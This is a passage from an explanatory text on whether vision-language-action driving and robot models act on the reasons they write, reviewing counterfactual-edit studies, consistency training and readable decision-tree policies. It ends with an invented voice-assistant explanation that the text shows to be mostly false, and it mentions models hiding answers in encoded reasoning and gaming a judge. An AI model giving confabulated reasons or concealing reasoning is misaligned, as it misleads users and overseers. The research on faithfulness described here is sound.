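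Zaman and Srivastava are right that a model's stated reasons can still be true when it doesn't mention a hint. But the omission is a fault if the reader wants to know what the answer depends on. Someone who saw only the argument for answer A would wrongly expect the model to choose A even without the professor's opinion.

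## Do self-driving models act on the reasons they state?

A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and outputs motor commands or a path, which is a list of positions for the car to reach over the next few seconds. Many driving models of this kind write a reason first, for example that the car will nudge left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side. Researchers can measure the reason's influence in metres, because it leads to steering and not, as in a chatbot, to more text. If the path would have been the same whatever the reason said, then the path is in effect a fast decision.

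### From a sentence to a path

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four driving models that connect their text to their path in three ways.

AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then its movements in a single sequence, using a vocabulary that contains pieces of words and symbols for short movements. It predicts each movement from everything that came before, including the reasoning.

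In Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, a language model writes one sentence. A separate action module then starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into accelerations and curves. At each step, the module uses the language model's internal activity for the camera images, the car's recent motion and the sentence, so it could get everything it needs from the images without using the sentence.

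ORION's language model answers several rounds of questions about the scene, then passes a planning summary to a separate planner as a list of numbers. The planner never receives the answers as text.

In some other models, the path doesn't depend on the written reasoning at all. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, warns that if a model uses the same visual features to produce its text and its path separately, coherent reasoning may be a post-hoc rationalization.

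The order of explaining and planning also matters. *GridDriver* (Winter, Engel and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can write its explanation either before or after it plans the path. On the team's research vehicle, the model wrote its explanation after planning, so the explanation could not have influenced the path. In a check against camera images, 80% of the model's explanations were fully correct about the scene, but the check did not measure what produced the path.

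### How Alpamayo-R1 learned to give reasons

Nvidia hoped to make the written reason influence the driving decision. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), older collections of driving explanations contained many remarks, such as "sunny weather", that did not explain what the car did. Other explanations cited events that happened after the driver had decided.

Nvidia's own training data, Chain of Causation, avoids both problems. For a sudden event, labellers pick a moment about half a second before the driver's behaviour starts to change. They watch only the two seconds before that moment and mark anything that might matter, such as a red light. Then they watch the next six seconds, choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list, and write a sentence that links each decision to causes they have already marked. Language models such as GPT-5 label most of the collection's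 700,000 video segments by a similar procedure.

This is a real improvement, but the labels come from observers who saw what the driver did next and recorded what seemed a plausible cause, without asking the driver. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their own choices in much the same way, by judging what seems plausible. A model that imitates these labels learns which reasons usually go with which scenes and manoeuvres, and it could become very good at this without its sentences affecting its paths.

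Training the model to give reasons improved its driving. On difficult scenes, the best of its six predicted paths was on average 0.868 metres from the path the human drove, compared with 0.994 metres for a model trained to output only paths. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of cases instead of 17%. But Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model decides. Training on explanations might teach a network to represent the scene better, which could improve its paths even if the action module did not use the explanations.

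Nvidia also used reinforcement learning to reward the model when the manoeuvre it stated matched the one in its path, which raised a consistency score from 0.62 to 0.85. When Nvidia rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, the reasoning scored higher but matched the model's actions less often, and the consistency score fell to 0.53.

### Is the reasoning a by-product?

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, proposed that current training makes reasoning a by-product of planning. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. To test it, they trained several copies of an open model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on about 50,000 driving scenes and withheld different information from each copy. Most copies received a text description of the car's speed, recent positions and route. Their driving scores over three seconds, out of 100, were as follows:

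| What the model had | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, motion and route text, written reasoning | 92.4 |
| Images, motion and route text, no reasoning | 92.6 |
| Motion and route text only | 92.5 |
| Images and written reasoning only | 79.2 |

The model in the third row had no visual input. It did as well as the others because a car's recent motion predicts very well where it will be in three seconds. This is a version of the copycat problem.

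These comparisons show that training a model to reason didn't improve its planning. They don't show how a model that reasons uses its reasoning, and Manalu and colleagues criticize the study for this. But Song and colleagues also report direct tests. In one, they replaced the driving decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score fell by only 0.2 points. In another, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent positions, so that a car that had been moving left seemed to have been moving right. The planned manoeuvre switched sides too, while the written reasoning still correctly supported the original direction. They found this contradiction in every output they inspected.

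The mirrored histories are good evidence that the paths of these particular models followed the motion data and not the reasoning. The test with replaced decisions is weaker because a driving score can stay the same when the path changes, such as when a car can safely pass an obstacle on either side. To find out whether a sentence influences the path, we have to measure the path itself.

### Changing the reason but not the road

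Manalu and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, did this with models that their developers had already trained. They kept the images fixed, edited the reasoning that the model had written, and had the model produce a new path. They made five kinds of edit:

- **Delete:** remove the text.
- **Filler:** replace it with meaningless symbols of the same length.
- **Swap:** insert a decision from another scene, such as accelerating instead of slowing down for speed bumps.
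- **Mistake:** have another language model rewrite the decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right.
- **Negate:** use a template to deny the decision. If the car was going to stop for a pedestrian, the new text states that the way is clear and the car should continue.

A network may respond to any change in wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each piece of reasoning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

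Δ = *d*(edit) − *d*(paraphrase)

Here *d* is the average distance between matching points on the new and original paths. If an edit moves the path by 0.7 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2 metres, Δ is 0.5 metres.

To judge whether such a shift is large, the researchers compared it with the shift caused by blanking the cameras, which moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 3.28 metres on average. The table gives each Δ as a percentage of the shift from blanking the same model's cameras. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV, two collections of recorded driving.

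| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of normal text mattered more than its content. When the researchers told ORION to do something different from what it had decided, its planned path changed no more than when they paraphrased the text. Deleting the text had a larger effect, but this doesn't show that the models were using the reasons in it, because a model that has always planned with text may plan differently without it.

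Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Changing the meaning of its sentence moved the path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did, while deleting the sentence moved it barely further than paraphrasing it did. Cox and colleagues found a similar pattern with questions about anachronisms. The images and recent motion are probably enough to determine the path in most cases, so the sentence adds nothing when it agrees with them but can still change the path when it disagrees.

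A model's architecture alone doesn't determine how much its path depends on the reasons it states. AutoVLA has the most direct connection between words and movements, yet its path was less sensitive to the meaning of those words than the path of Alpamayo-1.5, which has a separate module that could have ignored them. The two Alpamayo models share an architecture, but the tested version of Alpamayo-R1 was trained only by imitation, while Alpamayo-1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning.

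Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled. This seems right for AutoVLA and ORION, but comparing against the effect of blanking the cameras may understate how much Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning affects its driving. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, and a model that fully obeyed an instruction to nudge right instead of left might move its path by only a metre or so. The rewritten decisions moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase on average, and its endpoint by 2.1 metres. A more informative test would compare these figures with how far the path would have moved if the model had carried out the rewritten decision.

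A car also shouldn't change its driving in response to every edit to its stated reasons. If a pedestrian is on the crossing and the edited text states that the way is clear, the car should still stop. A model that does so is safer than one that relies on the text, but its stated reason then probably isn't what made it stop.

### Removing the truck

The same researchers also ran a test in which they edited the camera images instead of the text. They used an image-editing program to erase the object that a model had cited as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and its shadow and reflections from every camera view. They discarded scenes in which traces of the object remained. Then they ran the model again and let it write new reasoning. They prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

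In their new reasoning, the models never treated the missing object as if it were still there. This is encouraging, because it means their stated reasons depended on the images. But the new path didn't always match the new manoeuvre. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. After the researchers removed the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed nearly the same.

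Manalu and colleagues give examples of this mismatch but no overall rate, so we can't tell how common it is. Researchers should check the path as well as the text, because someone who read only the two sentences in the truck example would conclude that the truck had made the car nudge right.

### Left, right and a bend in the road

Next, the researchers checked whether models that wrote "left" or "right" in their unedited outputs went that way. They took the direction of each path from the sideways position of its endpoint. AutoVLA's path matched its words in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about as often as a coin toss would.

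The edits showed that the content of AutoVLA's reasoning has little effect on its driving, so its high score isn't evidence that the reasoning determines where the car goes. The model also receives driving instructions, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left. The reasoning therefore predicts the car's direction well without causing it, so it is behaviourally but not mechanistically faithful.

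Alpamayo's low score may be due more to the measure than to the model. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths ended about seven metres apart, which suggests that many of them were turns at junctions. The Alpamayo models' text often describes nudges, which are much smaller. *Alpamayo-R1* defines a nudge within the lane as a temporary offset, so a car that has nudged left may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of a six-second path.

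Bends cause a further problem if we measure sideways from the direction in which the car was first pointing. After a distance *d* along a bend of radius *R*, a car has moved sideways by roughly

*d*² / 2*R*

A car that travels 60 metres around a gentle bend with a radius of 300 metres ends up 6 metres to the side. If the road bends right and the car nudges half a metre left to pass a cyclist, its endpoint is still well to the right. So if a model's nudges were small and the road bent either way, the direction it stated could match the side of its endpoint about half the time, even if it did exactly what it wrote.

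In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) had people compare Alpamayo-1.5's sentences with its paths. They collected 150 pairs in simulated versions of real drives, and judged 100 of the sentences to be true to the scene, safe and coherent. In 74 of these 100 cases, the path carried out the stated manoeuvre. We can't compare this directly with 71 of 155, because many of the sentences were about speed or staying in lane. Yu and colleagues also found that automated judges were better at spotting mismatches when they knew where the path ran relative to the lane, not just its raw coordinates. A fair test of nudges would measure the largest offset from the middle of the lane along the whole path.

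Of the 50 sentences that failed their check, 43 misdescribed the scene. One stated that the car should keep its distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. That sentence is false about the road but could still be faithful. If the model placed the vehicle in the wrong lane and slowed down for it, the sentence correctly states the model's reason, even though the reason was mistaken.

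A mismatch is a useful warning even if we don't know whether the words influence the path. Among the 100 reliable sentences, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched.

### Does the model know what matters?

Many things around a car could appear in a plausible explanation of how it drives. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three types. An object is active if the car would be moving differently had the object been absent for the past two seconds. It is dormant if it makes no difference now, but a single realistic change could cause it to make one within half a second. Any other object is a distractor. When a car drives through a green light, the light is active, a pedestrian waiting at the crossing is dormant, and a van parked at the side of the road is a distractor.

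The benchmark contains 7,285 questions about such scenes, including some about what would have happened if the light had been red. The best of 13 models, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% correctly, and the best driving model answered 69.3% correctly. Random guessing would score 45.8%. Alpamayo-1.5 scored only 36.9%, although it was built on a Cosmos-Reason model. Its score may be low partly because Chembu and colleagues marked an answer wrong if their program couldn't read it, which penalizes models that don't follow the required format.

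Eight of the ten driving models did better on active objects than on distractors, so they tended to say that irrelevant objects mattered. This is a reason for caution about their explanations, but a wrong answer doesn't show that the model steers by the wrong things. A ball catcher can also give a wrong answer and still catch the ball. The questions are about what mattered to the human-driven car in the recording. Across the 13 models, answer accuracy had almost no correlation with path accuracy.

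To test the link between reasoning and action more directly, Chembu and colleagues chose one scene, in which a car was accelerating straight through a green light. They replaced the models' reasoning with five incompatible accounts:

- A pedestrian was approaching the crossing.
- The light had turned red and the car had to brake at once.
- The car should accelerate.
- The car should turn left.
- The car should turn right.

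If the reasoning controlled the path, the five paths should have spread apart. Chembu and colleagues found that, with the images available, the paths stayed close together in all four models they tested. When they hid the images, the paths of one driving model, OpenREAD, began to spread, and hiding the car's motion history too made them spread further. Alpamayo-1.5's paths stayed together even with both hidden, and the researchers concluded that its path module never reads the reasoning.

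### Two results for one model

This conclusion conflicts with the KAIST study, in which changing the meaning of Alpamayo-1.5's sentence clearly moved its path. The methods differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| | KAIST study | CausalDriveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 349 | 1 |
| Source of the images | Nvidia's data, in the model's usual format | nuScenes, a different collection |
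| Measure | Average shift in metres | Plots judged by eye |
| Control for wording | Paraphrase | None |

A single scene can easily be unrepresentative, and on a clear road with a green light there is little for a sentence to change. A half-metre shift would also be hard to see on a plot of a path tens of metres long. It is harder to explain why an instruction to turn left had no visible effect when the model had neither images nor motion data. Perhaps such sentences don't affect its action module. But the result would be the same if the inserted text had never reached the module, and the experiment included no case in which text was known to change Alpamayo-1.5's path. The KAIST researchers checked their procedure by reinserting the model's own sentence in the same way as the edited ones.

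The KAIST result is therefore better evidence that the content of the sentence can influence Alpamayo-1.5. Yu and colleagues describe another study, VLADriveBench, that supports this result. VLADriveBench also intervened on the reasoning, in a driving simulator, and found that the reasoning shaped the actions of Alpamayo-1.5 but not those of ORION. The decoupling hypothesis thus fits ORION and the models that Song and colleagues trained, but is too strong as a claim about every driving model that reasons in words.

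Removing the sentence had similar effects in the two studies. In the KAIST study, deleting it moved Alpamayo-1.5's path no more than paraphrasing it did, to within a centimetre on average. In CausalDriveBench, hiding it while keeping the images and motion data made no visible difference. So when Alpamayo-1.5 writes that it is nudging left because of a truck, the truck may well be why the path bends left, but the model would probably have planned nearly the same path without the sentence.

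## Can a policy be trained so that its stated reasons are its real ones?

Alpamayo-1.5 can plan nearly the same path without its written sentence because its action module also receives the camera images. Developers could try to cut off that input, so that the car's response to a stopped truck depends on what it has written about the truck. They could also have the system check each action against the written plan before the car carries it out, or replace the network with a policy that engineers can read.

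### Acting only on the written reasons

Foutter and colleagues set out what closing the route would require. Their driving model writes a description of the scene (*z*₁), then a justification for a manoeuvre (*z*₂), then the manoeuvre itself (*z*₃), which it picks from a fixed list. If *o* is what the car observes and *a* is the path it plans, a strictly faithful policy has the form

π(*a*, *z* | *o*) = *p*(*z*₁ | *o*) × *p*(*z*₂ | *z*₁) × *p*(*z*₃ | *z*₂) × *p*(*a* | *z*₃)

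The left side is the probability that the policy writes the reasons *z* and plans the path *a* after observing *o*. Each factor on the right is the probability of one step, given only what follows the bar. The observation appears only in the first factor, so the model has no access to the images after it describes the scene. In an ordinary reasoning model, the last factor is *p*(*a* | *z*, *o*), so the model can choose a path directly from the observation without relying on its reasons.

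The condition implies a test. If we overwrite "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, whatever the images show.

No useful driving policy could meet this condition literally. The words "turn right" don't contain the radius of the corner, so a policy that planned from them alone would choose from the same range of paths at every junction. It would also act on every mistake in its description. If the description left out a cyclist, the car could not avoid him. Foutter and colleagues treat the formula as an ideal, and the model they train still uses the images when it plans.

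### Why a consistent story is not enough

Testing the condition directly means repeatedly overwriting the model's reasons, which is impractical during training. Foutter and colleagues therefore train the policy to make the scene, the reasons and the path agree, which is easier to check. They compare five pairs: scene and description, description and justification, justification and manoeuvre, manoeuvre and path, and justification and path. They prove that a strictly faithful policy would pass all five checks if the judge were perfect, but a policy that passes may still be unfaithful.

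The network could plan a path around a stopped truck from the images, and separately use the same images to write that the truck is blocking the right side, so the car will nudge left. All five pairs would agree, but deleting the text would not change the path.

The proof also needs the assumption that the policy's words have their usual meaning. A policy that turned left whenever it wrote "turn right" could satisfy the formula, since its path would depend only on its words, but it would fail the check on manoeuvre and path. To trust a written reason, we need an intervention to show that the words affect the path and a consistency check to show that they mean what we think they mean.

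### Rewarding consistency

To make the checks cheap enough for training, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label examples of each pair as consistent or inconsistent. Its labels matched the majority view of four people in 87–95% of cases, depending on the pair. They then trained a smaller model on these labels. This critic, which they named Pinocchio, was right 87% of the time on new examples, counting consistent and inconsistent pairs equally. Apart from a reward for correct formatting, the driving model received

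reward = −*d* + Σ log *c*(*u*, *v*)

where *d* is the average distance between its path and the human driver's, and *c*(*u*, *v*) is the critic's estimate of the probability that *u* and *v* agree. The sum runs over the five pairs. Because of the logarithm, one glaring contradiction costs more than several slight doubts. A single pair at 10% costs 2.3, while five pairs at 90% cost about 0.5 together.

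On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, all five pairs agreed in 61.4% of the model's outputs, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5% for one rewarded for reasoning that matched an expert's. The reported gains of 18 and 4 percent are percentage points. The paths became slightly less accurate, with an average error of 4.32 metres instead of 4.17. Gemini also scored these results, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what Gemini tends to accept.

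The researchers then edited hazards such as fires and oncoming vehicles into 66 scenes. In one, a cyclist falls into the road. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down, while the model trained with Pinocchio wrote that it would brake and did. The trained model's reasoning and path were both correct responses to the hazard in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes against three, which is too few to support much of a conclusion.

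None of these tests overwrote the trained model's reasons, so they show that its accounts became more coherent, but not that the accounts had more influence on its driving. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) describes a related approach for language models, which compares the inputs that mattered for a decision with those that mattered for its explanation. Training improved the match without making the models worse at their tasks. Such a match comes closer to showing a shared cause than agreement between sentences does, but the explanation could still have no effect on the decision.

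### Taking the question away

For language models, researchers have built the strict condition into the system itself. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, had a model write its reasoning, deleted the question, and made the model answer from the reasoning alone. Training rewarded reasoning that made the correct answer more likely. They compared this model with one that had similar training but kept the question:

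| Correct answers (%) | Before training | Question kept | Question deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| Many academic subjects (MMLU) | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 |

Under this condition, accuracy did not fall on science questions but fell 13 points on MMLU. When the researchers corrupted the reasoning, accuracy fell more for the model without access to the question, as expected if it relied on the reasoning.

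Such a model could still use a private code to hide the answer in its reasoning. Viteri and colleagues checked for this by giving the reasoning to other models, including GPT-2, which is too weak to decipher anything elaborate. The reasoning helped those models too, so it was probably ordinary language. The model could also decide before it starts writing, as the tool-calling models seemed to. Its reasoning would then misdescribe how it chose, even though the final answer depended on that reasoning. Viteri and colleagues accept this limit and aim for reasoning that is sufficient for the answer, not a full record of the process.

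### Checking the plan before the robot moves

Another approach leaves the policy unchanged and rejects actions that don't fit its stated plan. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) worked with a simulated robot arm that writes short plans such as "pick up the soup". In one test on familiar tasks, the plans were always correct, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry them out. For example, the arm might reach for the cream cheese instead.

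In their method, the policy proposes ten sequences of movements for the same plan, and a simulator predicts how each would end. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, then compares the predicted final image with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

The arm completed 94–97% of familiar tasks this way. On new combinations of skills it had already learned, the method did up to 15% better than earlier ones. When the researchers changed the background and the camera angle, success fell to 45%, still more than 17% above the next-best method. Choosing among ten candidates took 347 milliseconds.

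The check makes the plan a real cause of the movement, at least when the candidates differ. If the plan had named the butter, GPT-4o would have accepted a different sequence. The plan then faithfully explains what the movement was for, but not how the policy computed it or why it proposed those ten candidates. The check also can't help if all ten candidates are bad. The simulator could predict outcomes almost perfectly here because the robot existed only in simulation. A real robot would need a learned model of the world, which would make errors.

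### Correct reasons that change nothing

The plans in that study were mostly right, but the movements were wrong. Often the reasons themselves are wrong, and correcting them may not correct the action. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties of reasoning. Reasoning is correctable if someone can detect and repair its errors while the model is writing, and actionable if the repairs change the action in the intended direction.

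Their system, TRUST, is a separate model that receives the camera images and the unfinished reasoning and estimates whether the finished reasoning will be correct. If the estimate falls too low, TRUST adjusts the probabilities of the ten likeliest next pieces of text:

new probability of *w* ∝ π(*w*) × exp(β(*g*(*w*) − *ḡ*))

Here π(*w*) is the original probability of the piece *w*, *g*(*w*) is a score that is higher when *w* is more likely to lead to correct reasoning, *ḡ* is the average score of the ten, and β sets how strongly TRUST intervenes. The policy's weights stay frozen, so TRUST can affect the action only through the text.

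TRUST raised the share of Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning that Claude Opus 5 judged correct from 75.9% to 90.0%. The model's driving also changed. In one scene, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but its reasoning cited the green light for traffic going straight. When the researchers substituted reasoning that mentioned the arrow, the car slowed to a stop, and the error of its best predicted path fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02.

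They also ran 888 simulated drives. In the 300 where the uncorrected car had strayed furthest from the human driver's path, collisions fell 30%, from 46 to 32. Drives chosen because they went badly tend to go better on a second attempt, but a rival method that picked the best of four finished pieces of reasoning still had 46 collisions in the same drives, so this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In the other 588 drives, collisions rose slightly, from 98 to 104, so the benefit was confined to difficult situations. TRUST also made each step take about 81% longer.

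These results support the KAIST finding that the content of Alpamayo-1.5's sentence can influence its path. In the robot model DeepThinkVLA, by contrast, TRUST made the model's statements more accurate without improving its task performance. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 90.2% for statements about whether the robot was holding an object, and from 68.8% to 85.9% for statements about what to do next, but the success rate over 1,509 simulated tasks went from 78.9% to 78.3%.

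Karnik and colleagues then compared what the robot wrote with what its gripper did. When the robot stated an intention to grasp or release something, its gripper moved the stated way 9% of the time, moved the opposite way 15% of the time, and otherwise hardly moved. The 9% may understate how well the two match, because a robot can sensibly write "grasp the bowl" while its arm is still on the way there. But this doesn't explain why the gripper sometimes moved the opposite way.

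In a further test on 100 tasks, the robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Changing the text altered about a fifth to a quarter of the gripper's commands, but the alterations didn't match the new text's meaning.

Correcting the reasoning of a policy like this may even leave its readers worse off. If a robot writes that it is holding the pot when it isn't, its operators have a warning that something is wrong. After the correction, the text is accurate but the robot moves much as before, so the explanation is more plausible but no more faithful.

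### A policy that people can read

Engineers could use a policy whose workings are already readable instead of making a network write truthful reasons. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs that ends in an action. Our braking controller could be a tree that brakes if the camera reports an obstacle and tests the radar only if the camera reports nothing.

Trees are difficult to train directly, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extract them from trained networks. In their method, VIPER, the tree plays, the network labels each situation with the action it would have taken, and a new tree learns from the labels. Some mistakes matter far more than others, so VIPER gives each situation *s* a weight

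ℓ(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *V*(*s*) is the reward the network can expect from there, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the reward after taking action *a* first, and the minimum picks out the worst action. If every action is about equally good, the weight is close to zero and the tree needn't spend tests on that situation. A tree with 769 nodes (tests and final actions together) played the video game Pong perfectly. Without the weights, a perfect tree needed 7,967.

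Researchers can prove properties of decision trees that they can't prove for most networks. For a simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played 50 perfect games. They then used a program to search for counterexamples and found that the tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. They added one test to the tree, ran the program again, and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

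The original network did not miss that ball, though it may have had other flaws. If the tree moves the paddle, the tests it went through are exactly what it computed. But a tree used only to explain the network's play is a separate policy that usually agrees with the network, and here it would have wrongly predicted a miss.

The same is true of our controller. When both sensors report, a decision tree that tests the camera first will brake without reading the radar. "It braked because of the camera" correctly describes the computation if this tree runs the car, but not if the tree only imitates a controller that adds up both signals, even though the tree and that controller agree on every possible input.

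In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses this to argue against separate explanation models in general. If such a model agreed with the original everywhere, we could throw the original away and use the explanation. If it agrees 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and we don't know which. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that both use the same information. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica built a model that used race to imitate COMPAS, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

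Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending equally well. Her argument is strong when decisions are based on a table of meaningful facts. She acknowledges that deep learning has large advantages for images, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models too.

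### What the trees lose

Control policies range from easy cases to very hard ones, and so do the losses. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, extracted trees with at most 1,024 final actions from ten networks. Higher rewards are better:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
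| Running on two legs (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking on two legs (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees lost almost no reward at balancing the pole and did better than the network at landing, perhaps because the network had learned quirks of its training. On the two bodies with many joints, they lost 44% and 54% of the reward. Bastani and colleagues' tree had lost only 4% on HalfCheetah, but it had 9,757 nodes and a weaker network to match.

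A tree that large is faithful but hard to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always trace which tests led a VIPER tree to an action, but nobody could work through a deep tree in their head. A single decision is easier to follow, since a balanced tree of 9,757 nodes would reach each action after about 12 tests. But those tests might be a dozen thresholds on joint angles and speeds, which would accurately describe what the tree computed without explaining what the movement was for.

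Pruning helps on simple tasks. Ringer and Tokic cut the pole-balancing tree to six final actions without losing performance. But on a version of the landing task with finer controls, cutting the tree from 1,024 final actions to 32 lowered its reward from 90% of the network's to 78%. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, compared several kinds of readable policy and found that none offered the best compromise on every task.

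Cameras pose a further problem. The Pong tree received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, rather than the screen image. A driving tree would similarly need a network to turn camera images into facts like "pedestrian ahead". If the network mistook a shadow for a pedestrian, the tree would faithfully explain that the car braked because a pedestrian was reported, but it couldn't explain the network's error.

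### Delay and detail

In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) found that writing out reasons took up 53–70% of the time for each decision in the driving and robot-arm models they trained. To test whether actions need the text at all, they trained the same network in three ways. The first version acted on its written reasons. The second, also called TacitVLA, learned to write the same reasons, but the researchers blocked its action module from reading them. The third never learned to write reasons.

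| | Driving score (%) | Driving delay (ms) | Robot-arm success (%) | Robot-arm delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on its written reasons | 52.3 | 269 | 73.5 | 495 |
| TacitVLA | 52.5 | 127 | 72.9 | 147 |
| Never learned to write reasons | 46.4 | 127 | 67.6 | 147 |

Learning to give reasons improved the model's actions, but using those reasons to choose actions added almost nothing to the overall scores. The version that acted on its reasons did cause collisions in fewer drives, 5.5% compared with 6.7% for TacitVLA. TacitVLA is faster, and at 50 km/h a car travels about two metres in the time it saves.

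This result is awkward for the strict condition, because TacitVLA's path cannot depend on the reason it would give for that path. If it wrote the reason afterwards, the reason might still be accurate, since the same internal activity would contribute to both the path and the reason, but we would know that the words had not produced the action.

Memory is the exception. In one task, a robot has to press a button a set number of times, but its current view doesn't show how many presses it has made. Lu and colleagues let it keep a written list of the steps it has attempted and add to the list as it moves. TacitVLA succeeded 74% of the time with the list, compared with 8% for the version with neither list nor reasons. What the robot wrote earlier is therefore very likely part of what actually causes it to stop pressing. Words suit this job well because writing down a count loses no information.

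The exact curve of an arm's movement does lose detail when put into words. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that a written step such as "finish the first subtask" covers many separate movements and does little to specify the one needed now, and that language describes precise geometry poorly. Their model reasons in lists of numbers that it never turns into text. On two real robots, it completed 40% and 26% more subtasks than a leading model without such reasoning. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) also moves the written steps into internal states, mainly to save time.

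*Think Less, Act Early* (2026) compared a robot policy that reasoned in internal states with one that reasoned in words, giving each about 144 milliseconds per decision. The first succeeded 98.3% of the time and the second 78.8%. The time limit had cut the verbal reasoning short, and the policy did worse with half-finished reasoning than a simpler policy did with none (91.2%). The comparison therefore shows that reasoning in words does worse under a tight deadline, but not that it does worse when there is time to finish.

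Internal states may well be more faithful than sentences, in that the action depends on them, but people can't read them. *Think Less, Act Early* trained probes on its policy's states and found information about geometry and progress through the task. As with the Sokoban network, only an intervention could show whether the movements depended on that information.

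## What should an honest report say when no reasons were consulted?

When a policy has acted without reasons that anyone can read, its developers may still have to explain why it acted. They could have a language model write a reason afterwards, which would probably be convincing. Or they could report only what they know, which takes more work and makes a less satisfying story.

To see the difference, suppose our braking controller has stopped a car for a pedestrian at the kerb, and a passenger asks why. Suppose also that the camera and the radar each have a small learned detector that turns raw signals into "obstacle" or "no obstacle". The rule that connects these outputs to the brakes is the same as before. All the figures in this example are invented.

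### The tempting answer

The car's voice assistant is a language model with access to the camera footage. It answers:

> I noticed a pedestrian at the kerb and judged that he might step out. I decided to brake because his safety mattered more than a short delay. If he had been facing away from the road, I would have driven on.

Most passengers would be happy with this, but hardly any of it is true of the system that braked:

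| Clause | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "I noticed a pedestrian at the kerb" | Unsupported | The detectors reported an obstacle. They don't distinguish people from other objects. |
| "judged that he might step out" | False | Nothing in the system predicts how anyone will move. |
| "I decided to brake" | False | The car did brake, but the assistant had no part in it. |
| "because his safety mattered more than a short delay" | False | The controller has no value for safety or for delay, so it can't have compared them. |
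| "If he had been facing away from the road, I would have driven on" | False | In replays, the car braked just as often when he faced away. |

The last clause could do the most harm, because people might rely on it. An engineer who believed it would think the car can tell someone about to cross from someone waiting for a bus. If passengers then complained about needless braking at bus stops, she would look for the cause in the wrong place.

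### The same stop, reported honestly

An honest report on this stop could have five parts:

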